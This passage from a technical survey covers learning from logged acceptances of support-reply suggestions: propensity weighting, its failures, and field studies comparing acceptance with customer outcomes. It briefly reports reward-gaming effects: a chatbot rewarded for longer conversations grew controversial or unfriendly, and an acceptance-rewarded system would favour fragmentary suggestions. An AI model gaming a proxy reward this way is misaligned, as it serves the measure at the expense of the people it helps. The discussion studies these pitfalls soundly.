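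Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, tackle a related problem. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and learns which of many prompts to give it for each user, using logged responses such as clicks. With 1,000 possible prompts, the log contains few examples of each, and ordinary weights ignore the fact that different prompts can produce nearly the same sentence. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore weight each record by how likely the two policies were to produce any similar sentence:

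$$w_i = \frac{\pi(\phi(s_i) \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(\phi(s_i) \mid x_i)},$$

where $\phi(s)$ stands for the sentences close to $s$, with the closest counting most. If the old model wrote "Here is your tracking link" and the new one would write "You can track your parcel here", the record can still contribute.

A wide neighbourhood keeps the weights small but can introduce error by mixing sentences that people may respond to differently, and narrowing it to avoid that error brings back the extreme weights. The method measures closeness with a language model's numerical representations of the sentences, so its accuracy in support chat would depend on whether those representations separate "can refund" from "cannot refund".

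In an artificial test with 1,000 prompts, the method learned more from 500 records than the other methods did from 8,000. In a more realistic test, a language model wrote film descriptions for particular users. The method's improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times the other methods' average improvement. A model trained on film ratings generated the users' responses, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real clicks.

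*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the doubly robust idea to training language models on people's preferences. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with logs in which users chose the model themselves, so whatever led them to choose it may also affect how they judge its output. Recording the probability of each text would not correct this. The paper combines the log with a small randomised experiment. The log supplies many real tasks, for which any candidate model can write new text, but only the experiment supplies outcomes that the users' choice of model hasn't distorted. Logs of drafts that operators must request have a similar flaw.

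## What propensity weights cannot correct

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gave the right answer about replies A and B in the last section because the example met all the assumptions of the method. Operators had some chance of reading every reply, position affected only whether they read it, and the analyst knew how often they did. Support chat can break each of these assumptions. A better formula corrects some of the resulting errors, but in other cases no number of extra records would reveal which reply operators prefer.

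### Replies the ranker never showed

Propensity weights cannot correct for replies that the old ranker never showed. If the shop starts offering free redelivery of missing parcels, a program trained on the old log will still score a reply that makes this offer, but the score will only be an extrapolation from similar replies.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*, Niu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested how rankers perform when users never see some results. They simulated clicks on public collections of search results, trained rankers on the clicks, and scored each ranker's top five results against expert ratings, with 1 as a perfect score. A ranker trained with inverse propensity scoring (IPS) scored 0.638 when the simulated users saw only the top ten results and 0.678 when they could see the whole list. A ranker trained on uncorrected clicks scored about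 0.66 in both cases.

### When one acceptance hides another

Suppose the software shows "Here is your tracking link" above "You can track your parcel here". Operators think the two are equally good and always take the upper one. The lower reply gets no acceptances, so dividing its acceptances by the chance that operators read it still gives zero. If the software had shown it alone, operators would have taken it just as often as the upper one. Weighting whole suggestion sets avoids this mistake but greatly increases variance.

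Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, asked what kinds of behaviour a correction like IPS could ever handle. He considered every method that turns each record into a number and averages the numbers. Let $x$ be the way the software displayed a reply, such as its position. If the method counts an acceptance as $f(1,x)$ and a display without one as $f(0,x)$, its average result is

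$$P(\text{accept})\,[f(1,x) - f(0,x)] + f(0,x).$$

Suppose this has to equal the reply's merit $r$, meaning how good the reply is on its own. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{accept}) = \alpha_x r + \beta_x.$$

The slope and offset can depend on how the software displayed the reply but not on the reply's merit. So unless the analyst controls how the old ranker displays replies, these methods can guarantee a correct answer only if the probability of acceptance rises linearly with merit. Oosterhuis's doubly robust method also assumes this linear relationship.

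People who compare several replies and choose one don't behave this way. In one of his examples, a person picks each item with a probability equal to its share of the total merit of all the options. If the other suggestions and the operator's own reply have a combined merit of 0.5, a suggestion of merit $r$ has an acceptance rate of $r/(r + 0.5)$.

| Merit of the suggestion | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
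| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 64% |

The first 0.4 of extra merit adds 33 percentage points, and the next 0.4 adds only 14. A correction tuned to estimate the merit of the first two suggestions correctly would estimate the third's at 0.67 instead of 0.9, no matter how long the log is.

The cascade model does fit the straight line, because its slope is the chance that no reply higher up satisfied the operator, which depends only on the other replies. The guarantee can therefore hold for a long vertical list, but it fails for three short buttons that people see all at once.

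For buttons, an analyst could fit the choice formula directly to the log. Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on the behaviour that such fitted models can describe, but also no general guarantee that they find the true merits. This formula would also misjudge the two tracking links. It assumes that a new suggestion takes acceptances from all the others in proportion to their shares, but a second tracking link takes them mostly from the first.

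An inexact correction can still help. Niu and colleagues simulated users who compared neighbouring results before clicking, which breaks the straight-line assumption. All but one of the corrections they tested beat uncorrected clicks, and the best raised the score from 0.666 to 0.687. They think the corrections helped because they partly removed the strong position bias that was also in the clicks.

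### Acceptances that come from trust

IPS corrects for acceptances that are missing because operators didn't read a reply. Under trust bias, operators also accept unsuitable replies because the software ranked them highly. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that no choice of weights can remove this effect in general.

In the trust example from the section on display order, no single pair of position weights works for both suitable and unsuitable replies. Replies that never suit the message were accepted 30% of the time in first position and 5% in third. To rate two such replies equally, an acceptance in third position would need six times the weight of one in first. For replies that always suit, the rates were 90% and 40%, so an acceptance in third position would need 2.25 times the weight.

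Their remedy is the slope-and-offset correction from the same section, applied to each record. If $c_i$ is 1 when the operator accepted the reply in record $i$ and 0 when she didn't, the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i - \beta_{k_i}}{\alpha_{k_i}}.$$

In the example, the first position has a slope of 0.6 and an offset of 0.3, and the third has a slope of 0.35 and an offset of 0.05. Suppose a refund offer always comes first and suits 20% of messages, while an apology always comes third and suits 40%.

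| | Acceptance rate | Divided by the chance of reading | With slope and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund offer, first | 42% | 0.42 / 1 = 0.42 | (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Apology, third | 19% | 0.19 / 0.5 = 0.38 | (0.19 − 0.05) / 0.35 = 0.40 |

IPS ranks the refund offer above the apology, but the slope-and-offset correction reverses the order because it lowers a reply's score for every display that isn't accepted. Each such display lowers the refund offer's score by 0.5 and the apology's by about 0.14. The refund offer loses more because operators ignored it in the most trusted position, where it had an advantage. The correction therefore needs an accurate record of every display, whereas simple IPS needs only the accepted replies and the number of messages.

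The correction also needs accurate slopes and offsets. If the analyst used 0.15 instead of 0.30 as the first position's offset, the refund offer's estimate would be 0.45, which would put it back ahead of the apology. Vardasbi and colleagues show that errors of this kind remain even with unlimited data.

Here too, a correction can be useful without being exact. An earlier method gave less weight to acceptances in highly trusted positions and improved email search, although Vardasbi and colleagues proved that it remained biased.

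### Facts missing from the log

Suppose the shop's order system records which parcels are lost. The ranker uses that record to put a refund offer first when the parcel is lost and third when it isn't, but the log keeps only the chat. Operators always read all three replies. They accept the refund offer 60% of the time when the parcel is lost and 10% of the time when it isn't.

An analyst who compares the same reply in first and third position will find acceptance rates of 60% and 10%, and conclude that operators read the third position a sixth as often as the first. The analyst will then give every acceptance in third position six times the weight it should have. The estimate for an apology that operators accept 12% of the time in that position would be 72%.

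*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) reproduced this problem in a simulation based on Bing search data. The ranker that collected the clicks used 136 facts about each result, but the model that learned from the clicks had only 100 of them. The model misjudged the effect of position, and the error grew as the ranker varied its order less. Weighting each record by one over the probability that the ranker had put that result in that position removed the ranker's influence. It didn't remove the error from the missing facts themselves, and it had no effect when the ranker's order was fixed.

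Facts that only the operator knows, such as what a courier told her on the phone, distort an average less if they are unrelated to what the ranker shows. In the refund example, if only the operator had seen the order system's information, and half of the parcels were lost, the log would correctly show that operators accept the offer 35% of the time, but it couldn't show which customers should get the offer.

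Propensity weights can also leave out differences in reading habits. Suppose one operator reads all three replies and another reads only the first, so the average chance of reading the third is 50%. If software that learns a separate ranking for each operator puts apologies third mainly for the first operator, dividing by 0.5 will count her acceptances twice, even though she always reads the third reply. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed weights that account for who is reading. They proved that these weights are unbiased under some assumptions and less noisy than calculating a separate propensity for every person and display.

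### Rankers that keep a fixed order

If a ranker always puts good replies first, selections can't show whether a reply was chosen for its merit or its position. Smart Reply's split of 45, 35 and 20 percent across its three positions has this problem. Varying the order can separate the two, but only some variations do. Oosterhuis gives an example with four items shown in two orders.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
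|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | A, 90% | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
| The other order | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

Assume that the position-based model is correct and that people always read the first position. A then has a merit of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and people read the second position 80% of the time. C has twice the merit of D, but C's merit could be anything from 0.4, if people always read the third position, to 1, if they read it 40% of the time. C could therefore be the best of the four or worse than both A and B. The percentages in the table are exact, so more records of the same orders wouldn't help, but one more order with C in second place would settle the question.

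Hager and colleagues state the general condition in terms of a network in which two positions are linked if the same reply has appeared in both. If the links connect all the positions, directly or indirectly, the analyst can separate merit from position, provided that the model of behaviour is right. For three replies, it is enough to swap the first and second in some messages and the second and third in others.

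They also proved that similar items can substitute for identical ones if the model gives similar items similar scores. In their simulations, a model that scored results by their features recovered the effect of position from a ranker whose order never changed, while a model with a separate score for each result couldn't do so without swaps. For support replies, a model could compare "Sure, here is the link" in first position with "Here's the link" in third. But the more features a model uses, the fewer replies count as similar, and a model that uses too few may treat "can refund" and "cannot refund" as nearly the same reply.

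Ordinary methods would give a single merit for C, determined by where training happened to stop, with no warning of any of this. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) train a model that outputs a range of plausible values for every position and item. They acknowledge that, in theory, their training objective favours ranges that shrink to a point, so the widths of the ranges are only a rough guide to uncertainty.

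### Tests on simulated and real clicks

How much these failures matter depends partly on how well the analyst knows what people read. In the main test by Niu and colleagues, the simulated users followed the position-based model exactly and clicked on lists ordered by a weak ranker.

| Ranker | Score for the top five results |
|---|---|
| The one that collected the clicks | 0.618 |
| Trained with IPS, propensities estimated from the log | 0.638 |
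| Trained on uncorrected clicks | 0.660 |
| Trained with IPS, propensities from a shuffling experiment | 0.699 |
| Trained on expert ratings | 0.715 |

IPS did worse than no correction when the propensities were estimated from the log, but it closed most of the gap to expert ratings when they came from an experiment. On a second collection of search results, even propensities estimated from the log raised the score from 0.357 to 0.380.

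Corrected clicks often worked no better than uncorrected ones when the ranker that collected them was already good or varied its order a lot. Niu and colleagues suggest that a good ranker puts few relevant results low down, so clicks there are more likely to be mistakes, and the weights magnify those mistakes. When the order was completely random, uncorrected clicks worked best, because position did not favour any result.

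The largest public test on real clicks uses a log of 1.2 billion searches from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The researchers who released the log found that four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this finding, because shuffling the search results in the test set scored higher than any of the original rankers. Hager and colleagues removed placeholder pages, trained a better language model to represent the text, and tuned the methods on about 1.8 million searches. Experts had rated the results of 6,985 test queries, and a ranker's score is the sum of the ratings of its top ten results, with higher positions counting more.

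| How training used the clicks | No correction | IPS | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.546 | 7.436 | 7.657 |
| Whole lists | 7.844 | 7.885 | 7.890 |
| Pairs of results | 8.233 | – | 8.216 |

Changing how training used the clicks mattered far more than correcting for position. Adding IPS when training the language model itself on whole lists lowered the score from 8.478 to 7.450. BM25, an old word-matching formula, scored 9.544 without learning from any clicks.

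The log did contain position bias. Four ways of estimating it gave similar answers, with people paying much more attention to the top results, and the corrected models predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones. Hager and colleagues took the agreement as a sign that the effects of merit and position could be separated. But they also thought that results had probably changed position because Baidu's ranker used information missing from the log. As in the refund example, that could have biased all four estimates in the same direction.

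They caution against judging the whole field by their results. They corrected only for position bias, and the experts rated many results that were probably much less relevant than those users had seen. Experts and users may also want different things. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) points out that clicks reflect not only how well a page's text matches the query but also qualities such as its authority and practical usefulness. A company that wants to forecast acceptances might reasonably care more about the improved click predictions. However, those predictions were for results in Baidu's existing order, which a new ranker would change.

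*RewardRank* (2025) describes a ranker trained on whether users clicked anything in the list, and reports a score of 8.42 on the Baidu test, slightly above the best result in the table but still well below BM25. The same signal is available for reply suggestions, since the log already shows whether the operator took any of them.

### Why drafts are harder than fixed lists

Unlike a stock reply, a long draft from a language model will probably never appear again. If a draft had 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the chance of generating it would be about one in a quadrillion.

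As the last section showed, weights become more extreme as drafts get longer. To see how fast, suppose the new and old models' log probabilities for a token differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that these differences are independent and roughly normal. For drafts of $L$ tokens, the effective sample size as a share of the log is then

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx e^{-L\sigma^2}.$$

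If $\sigma$ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 67% of the number of records for 10-token replies, 14% for 50-token drafts and 0.03% for 200-token drafts. Ten thousand records of 200-token drafts would therefore count as about three. If the company set the old model to always pick the most likely token, the model could have written only one draft for each message, and every other draft has a propensity of zero.

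An operator who sees only one draft also has nothing to compare it with, so her acceptance may show only that the draft was good enough to save her the typing.

#### Testing styles, intents and models

A company can still learn from drafts by randomising something broader than their exact words. For each message, the software could choose at random between an instruction to write warmly and one to write briefly. Each style then has a propensity of one half, and the company doesn't need to know the probability of the text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 53%, it would need roughly 4,400 messages per style. The retailer whose operators sent 100,000 messages a month would have enough in about three days if every message came with a draft.

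The software could randomise intents in the same way, offering a refund in some drafts and a replacement in others, as long as the shop's rules allow both. To compare whole models, it would make more sense to assign each operator to one model for several weeks, because operators need time to learn how far they can trust it. To compare drafts directly, the software could occasionally show two side by side in random order, as Airbnb did.

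These tests show which style, intent or model operators accept more often on average, but they can't rank individual drafts. The comparison also has to include every message in each group. Leaving out messages where the operator ignored the draft would undo the randomisation, since she may have ignored it because of its style.

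## When acceptance and good outcomes come apart

A randomised test can show which suggestions operators accept more often, without the bias that remains after propensity weighting. But it still measures only acceptance. The customer with the missing parcel never sees the suggestions and cares only about getting the parcel or a refund.

### Whose preference a click records

Suppose the missing parcel was a birthday present. The customer wants a refund today to buy a present somewhere else. The shop would rather send a replacement to keep the sale. The operator has three other chats open and can send a tracking link with one click, whereas a refund or a replacement means filling in a form. She sends the tracking link, and a ranker trained on her choice will suggest tracking links for the next missing parcel.

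If the shop judges operators by how many chats they finish in an hour, her choice to accept a suggestion also partly reflects that target. The shop would then be training its software on a preference it created, one that costs it money when the customer writes again the next day.

The interests of the operator, the customer and the shop often align. For example, none of them gains from a wrong delivery date. An operator may also protect the customer and the shop by rejecting a suggested refund that she knows the shop's rules forbid. But each of the usual measures reflects one party's interests more closely than the others'.

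| Measure | Closest to the interests of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The operator | A reply may be just good enough to save typing |
| Survey answer or rating | The customer | Most customers don't answer, and some are rating the shop's rules |
| Repeat contact | The customer and the company | Some customers give up, and others return for reasons no reply could change |
| Chats closed without an operator | The company | A customer who gives up counts as a success |

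### Microsoft's help topics

Clicks can be a poor guide to whether a problem was solved, even when suggestions go straight to customers without an operator in between. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case at Microsoft. A customer who pressed "Get help" in the Windows 10 Settings app saw up to six help topics before typing anything. Editors had picked the topics by hand, and most of the roughly 200 settings pages showed the same six. Microsoft replaced these lists with a policy that learned from customers' responses and could choose among about 3,000 topics.

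For each topic on each page, the policy kept two records. One counted how often customers who saw the topic clicked it. The other counted how often those who answered the survey question "Did this solve your problem?" said yes. The policy used Thompson sampling to draw a plausible rate from each record, then ranked the topics by

$$P(\text{click}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{click}).$$

In a live test, more customers engaged with the bot under the new policy than with the editors' lists. "Assumed success", where the bot gave an answer and the customer neither asked for a human nor called the answer unhelpful, also rose. Microsoft gave the new policy to nearly everyone but kept a small share of customers on the old lists. Over time, the rate of solved problems, the team's most important measure, fell compared with the old lists, and the other gains shrank.

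Sajeev and colleagues don't say what caused the fall, but the formula may explain it. Suppose 30% of customers click topic A, which solves the problem for 30% of them, while 10% click topic B, which solves it for 70%. A ranks higher, with a score of 0.09 to B's 0.07. But customers who click nothing can type a question instead. If typing solves half of their problems, showing only A to 100 customers solves 9 + 35 = 44 problems, and showing only B solves 7 + 45 = 52. A solves fewer because more customers click it instead of typing, which would have helped more of them.

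The revised policy weighted the two rates separately:

$$\log Q = \lambda \log Q_{\text{click}} + (1-\lambda)\log Q_{\text{survey}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{click}}$ and $Q_{\text{survey}}$ are the two sampled rates, and each settings page has its own λ, which is lower when the page has enough survey answers. The ranking stays the same at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 0.2, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.47, so B moves to the top.

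Microsoft tested the revised policy against the editors' lists, then monitored it for several weeks after release. The changes are relative to the old lists, so a 2.4% rise in the rate of solved problems is smaller than 2.4 percentage points.

| Measure | First test | Later monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, among answered surveys | +1.1% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Sessions passed to a human | −1.7% (not significant) | −4.1% |
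| Assumed success | +2.9% | +4.7% |
| Customers who engaged with the bot | +2.1% | +4.5% |

Customers answered the survey in only about one session in five, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Microsoft also treated each session separately, so a customer who said yes and came back the next day with the same problem still counted as a success. Even so, the drop in sessions passed to a human is consistent with the survey results.

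The measures diverged more sharply in another part of the bot, which suggests topics after the customer has typed a question. When the team trained that part to reduce requests for a human as well as to solve problems, it improved on both measures, but assumed success fell by 1.7%. In a different test, an old rule-based system sent fewer customers to a human than its replacement did, so a company that looked only at call-centre costs would have kept it, even though the replacement solved more problems. Sajeev and colleagues say the replacement probably sent more customers to a human because it more often showed no result when nothing matched the question.

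Microsoft's customers chose among the topics themselves and knew what they wanted, yet they still clicked on topics that didn't solve their problems. With reply suggestions, the operator's interests can widen this gap between what gets accepted and what solves the customer's problem.

### Valuing a suggestion by what it leads to

Search engines can score suggested queries without treating people's choices as correct. In *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*, Block, Kidambi and colleagues (2022) point out that a system trained to predict which query people will choose can only become as good at searching as they are. Their method instead scores a suggested query by how easily it would lead a shopper to the product they eventually wanted.

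Suppose a shopper types "running", picks the suggestion "running shoes", and buys a trail shoe that was tenth in the results. The shop can run its search engine again with other queries. "Trail running shoes" would have put the same shoe second, and "running socks" wouldn't have returned it at all. If $\bar q$ is the query the shopper used, $a$ is the shoe, and $p_k$ is the chance that a shopper looks at the result in position $k$, the estimated value of another query $q$ is

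$$\hat u(q) = \frac{p_{\text{rank of } a \text{ under } q}}{p_{\text{rank of } a \text{ under } \bar q}}.$$

If attention is proportional to one over the rank, "trail running shoes" scores (1/2)/(1/10) = 5. The query the shopper used always scores 1, and "running socks" scores 0.

This is inverse propensity scoring applied to queries, so on average it gives the chance that the shopper would have seen the shoe with the other query. The analyst has to know how attention falls with rank and assume that the shopper would want the same shoe whichever query they used.

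Block and colleagues tried the method on a simulated log built from Amazon product titles and on real records from an online shop. Their system first shortlisted promising queries, then ranked them.

| Query chosen | Simulated log | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| The one the shopper used | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A random one from the shortlist | 0.79 | 1.29 |
| The system's first choice | 1.30 | 1.98 |
| The best one, chosen with knowledge of the purchase | 2.59 | 3.89 |

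The shop's customers apparently used queries far from the best available. But the researchers used the same formula to train the ranker and to produce these scores, and they didn't show the new suggestions to live shoppers. When they trained on the simulated log with a wrong assumption about attention, the system's first choice still scored 1.19 or 1.24, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the exact rates.

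#### What replies would need

The method works because anyone can rerun a search engine, but a support company can't go back and see how a customer would have responded to a different reply. It might be able to use a similar method when the reply only points to a solution. If a customer tries two help articles and the second one works, the company can credit every reply that would have linked to the second article first. The same record can't show whether a warmer apology would have kept the customer from leaving.

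For other replies, the company would need to vary the suggestions at random and record what happened afterwards. The propensity weights described earlier work just as well when the outcome is whether the customer returned with the same problem instead of whether the operator accepted the suggestion. The company can then estimate the effect of showing a suggestion, which includes the effect of operators taking, editing or ignoring it. A reply that operators always reject would score no better than showing nothing, even if customers would have liked it.

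This method treats each message as a separate case, but a chat has many messages and only one outcome. If the software made nine suggestions before the refund went through, we can't tell from the outcome which of them helped. The simplest solution is to randomly assign each chat to one of two rankers, which allows a fair comparison of the rankers but provides little information about any single reply.

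### T-Tech's test of operators' style

A company might hope to avoid needing outcome data by training software to write what good operators write. Stoianov and colleagues tested this idea with T-Tech's assistant, which answers customers directly. They sorted customers' questions into 15 kinds of situation and made an answer template for each, with blanks for details such as amounts and dates. One version of the assistant was rewarded for following the template's steps, level of detail and tone, as well as for making supported claims and addressing the customer's need. They compared it with the version T-Tech eventually adopted, which was rewarded for covering operators' verified claims.

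A language model compared the two versions' answers with the templates, seeing each pair in both orders. The style-trained version won 74.2% of the 415 votes that weren't ties. On 1,500 other pairs, the judging model's agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is reasonably good by the usual standards.

In live use, however, the style-trained version did worse than its rival. In a nine-day trial with about 3,800 customers in each group, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for its rival. Compared with T-Tech's old scripted bot, the style-trained version cut operators' time per customer by 11.0% and its rival by 28.6%. Reviewers found serious errors in 2.8% of the style-trained version's conversations and 0.9% of its rival's.

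The two versions' rewards differed in several other ways, so the trial doesn't show that the pursuit of style caused the worse results. Still, the version with worse results scored higher on a carefully checked measure of resemblance to operators. The most likely explanation is that operators' answers work partly because of what operators know and can do, which a template doesn't capture.

Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can close without the problem being solved, so they tracked other measures in a larger test of the adopted version, with more than 17,000 conversations in each group.

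| Measure | Scripted bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer back within two days | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer back within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction, out of five | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The company gained most, with a rise of 17.5 percentage points on its own measure. Customers came back less often, which suggests that many closures were real solutions, but the difference was smaller after five days than after two. Customer satisfaction fell slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and only about one customer in ten gave a score. Nothing here suggests that the assistant harmed customers.

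### What happens when acceptance becomes the target

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict how much time a GitHub Copilot suggestion would save, so they based their rule for when to show one on the probability that the programmer would accept it. They also warned about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Their own results include an example. In their test data, programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The display rule could hide 529 of them, including about 46 that programmers had accepted. That would leave 471 suggestions with 179 acceptances, a rate of 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expected to be too high, but their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.) The acceptance rate would rise by more than 15 percentage points even though the suggestions were no better and programmers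 accepted a fifth fewer of them. Hiding these suggestions may well save enough reading time to be worth it, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure that. Mozannar and colleagues say that finding out would take a study of programmers at work.

Using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show is riskier. Suppose the software can write a five-line solution, and each line has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. She would accept the first line 90% of the time but the whole solution only 59% of the time, so a system rewarded for acceptance would offer her one line at a time. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment with shortened solutions, described earlier, the model favored such fragments once some code was on the screen, but it didn't clearly favor any length when the screen showed only a description of the task.

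Other kinds of implicit feedback have similar faults. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained a social chatbot on signals from its past conversations. Rewarding longer conversations could make its messages more controversial or unfriendly, presumably because people stay to argue. Rewarding positive reactions could reduce such messages.

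### Use, speed and solved problems at Alibaba

To learn whether accepting suggestions improves support, an analyst can't simply compare chats in which operators used one with chats in which they didn't. At Alibaba, the operators with the lowest customer ratings used the assistant most, so a simple comparison would make it look harmful. Ni and colleagues avoided this by using the random assignment of operators to the assistant:

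$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access on the outcome}}{\text{effect of access on use}}.$$

Access raised average use by a little under a quarter, so the estimated effects of use are about four times those of access. This assumes that access affects outcomes only through use. Outcomes didn't change for operators who had access and never used it, which supports that assumption.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
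|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were one or two | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer back with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

With the assistant, customers got faster service and liked it better, but about as many had to come back. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what Alibaba's rules allowed operators to do. If the rules forbid a refund, for example, a clearer message about it doesn't help much.

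An earlier field study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) looked at a similar assistant in technical support for businesses. According to Ni and colleagues' summary, the assistant raised the number of problems operators solved per hour, especially among less skilled operators, with little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems solved. Both studies found that suggestions made operators faster, but not that a larger share of customers' problems got solved.

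Alibaba's records also show that acceptance is only loosely related to whether a suggestion is correct. Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem named in a suggestion matched the one the operator recorded at the end of the chat. They divided operators into fifths by their earlier customer ratings.

| Operators | Used a suggestion when it matched | Used one when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
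| Highest-rated fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

At Alibaba, a correct diagnosis raised use of a suggestion by about four percentage points, while use differed by about 20 points between the two groups of operators. Acceptance was therefore better evidence of which group the operator belonged to than of whether the suggestion was right. The categories are broad, so some matching suggestions may have been useless, and others may have contained a helpful sentence even though they didn't match.

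Access raised the lowest-rated operators' ratings by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered the highest-rated operators' by 0.28. These estimates may be too large, because Ni and colleagues sorted operators by the same four weeks of ratings that they used as the baseline, and people who score very low in one month tend to score nearer the average in the next. Comparing operators with similar ones who lacked the assistant should remove that drift. But the estimate for the lowest-rated group is almost the same as its simple before-and-after change of 0.80, so the comparison seems to have removed almost no drift.

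Other evidence of harm to the best operators doesn't depend on ratings. When these operators had access to the assistant, their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return within three days. When they used it, they also appeared to spend more time in other chats and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant encouraged them to handle more conversations at once. If so, an accurate suggestion could save time in one chat but make the service worse in another, and the record of its acceptance wouldn't show that harm.

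### Asking operators for more than a click

Airbnb's *Agent-in-the-Loop* system asks operators to decide whether to use a reply, but also to compare two replies, record how much better one is, and give reasons. Operators also record whether the software consulted relevant sources. Zhao and colleagues tested what the comparisons and the decisions to use a reply each contribute to training.

They scored the resulting models on helpfulness and citations. The helpfulness score combined a score from a model of people's preferences with a language model's rating against Airbnb's business criteria. The citation score measured how much the sources each model cited overlapped with those people cited.

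| Training data | Helpfulness | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None of these judgements | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Replies that operators clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Only those they also decided to use | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on comparisons alone made the replies seem more helpful but made their citations worse. An operator can prefer one reply over another without being willing to send either, and the comparisons may have rewarded replies that read well but relied on the wrong sources. Adding the requirement that operators would use the reply reversed the decline in citation quality and kept about a third of the gain in helpfulness. Acceptance therefore provided information that the comparisons lacked.

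In the pilot, reviewers preferred the newly trained system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%, and operators' adoption rate rose by 4.5%. Collecting the judgements during normal work also cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks. But the judgements were all made by operators or based on Airbnb's own standards. If a reply was rejected as "too long", we still don't know whether the customer would have minded the length.

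### The case for acceptance

Companies can measure acceptance immediately on nearly every suggestion, whereas repeat contacts take days to appear and most customers never rate their chats. At Alibaba, customers rated about 15% of chats, and operators sent an average of 12 messages per chat. The table uses Alibaba's figures to estimate how much data a company would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points. The estimates assume that every operator message comes with a suggestion and that chats are independent.

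| Measure | Change | Chats needed | Operator messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 50% to 53% | – | 4,400 |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% to 35% | 4,000 | 47,000 |
| Ratings of one or two | 35% to 32% | 26,000 | 300,000 |

Real changes in outcomes may be smaller than this. Detecting the 1.2-point fall in poor ratings that Alibaba's assistant produced would take about six times as many chats. Outcomes also depend on things a reply can't affect, such as whether the courier finds the parcel, while an operator's decision is at least about the suggestion she was shown.

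Operators can catch replies that an outcome measure would reward by mistake. Software that learned only from customers' ratings might promise refunds that the shop won't pay, since customers may give a rating before they find out. An operator who knows the shop's rules would refuse to send that promise.

A company can act on acceptance data right away and use evidence about outcomes as it arrives. Microsoft's revised score relies more on clicks where surveys are scarce and shifts towards the surveys as answers accumulate. A support company could update its ranker every week on what operators accept, while keeping a small random group of operators on an older version. After a month or two, it could compare the share of each group's customers who had written again about the same problem.

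## How learning from selections narrows the suggestions

A company that updates its ranker every week on what operators accept also determines what they can accept the following week. If operators often accept the tracking link this week, the new ranker will show it more often, and next week it will collect more acceptances partly because more operators see it. This feedback loop can narrow the suggestions even if nobody's preferences change.

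### One turn of the loop

1. The ranker picks a few replies, out of the many it could show, and displays them.
2. The operator accepts one or writes her own.
3. The company trains a new ranker on the record, usually treating accepted replies as good examples.
4. The new ranker picks the next replies, and operators choose among those.

Users can't accept a reply that the ranker leaves out. Suggestions can also influence later training when a model doesn't learn from clicks. Smart Reply learned from emails that people had sent, but it soon assisted with 10% of Inbox's mobile replies. Unless Google removed those replies from later training data, each new model would have learned partly from its predecessor's suggestions.

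Suggestions can narrow in several ways. The software may suggest fewer distinct replies overall, so that every customer with a missing parcel gets the same sentence. The replies within one set may become more alike, until the operator is choosing among three wordings of the same message about the tracking link. Replies that suit only a minority of customers, such as an offer to phone those who find typing difficult, may also disappear. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

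### Losing replies by chance

Suppose two replies are equally good, and operators accept each of them 30% of the time. The company shows each one ten times and retires whichever has fewer acceptances. The chance of a tie is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\left[\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k}\right]^2 \approx 0.19,$$

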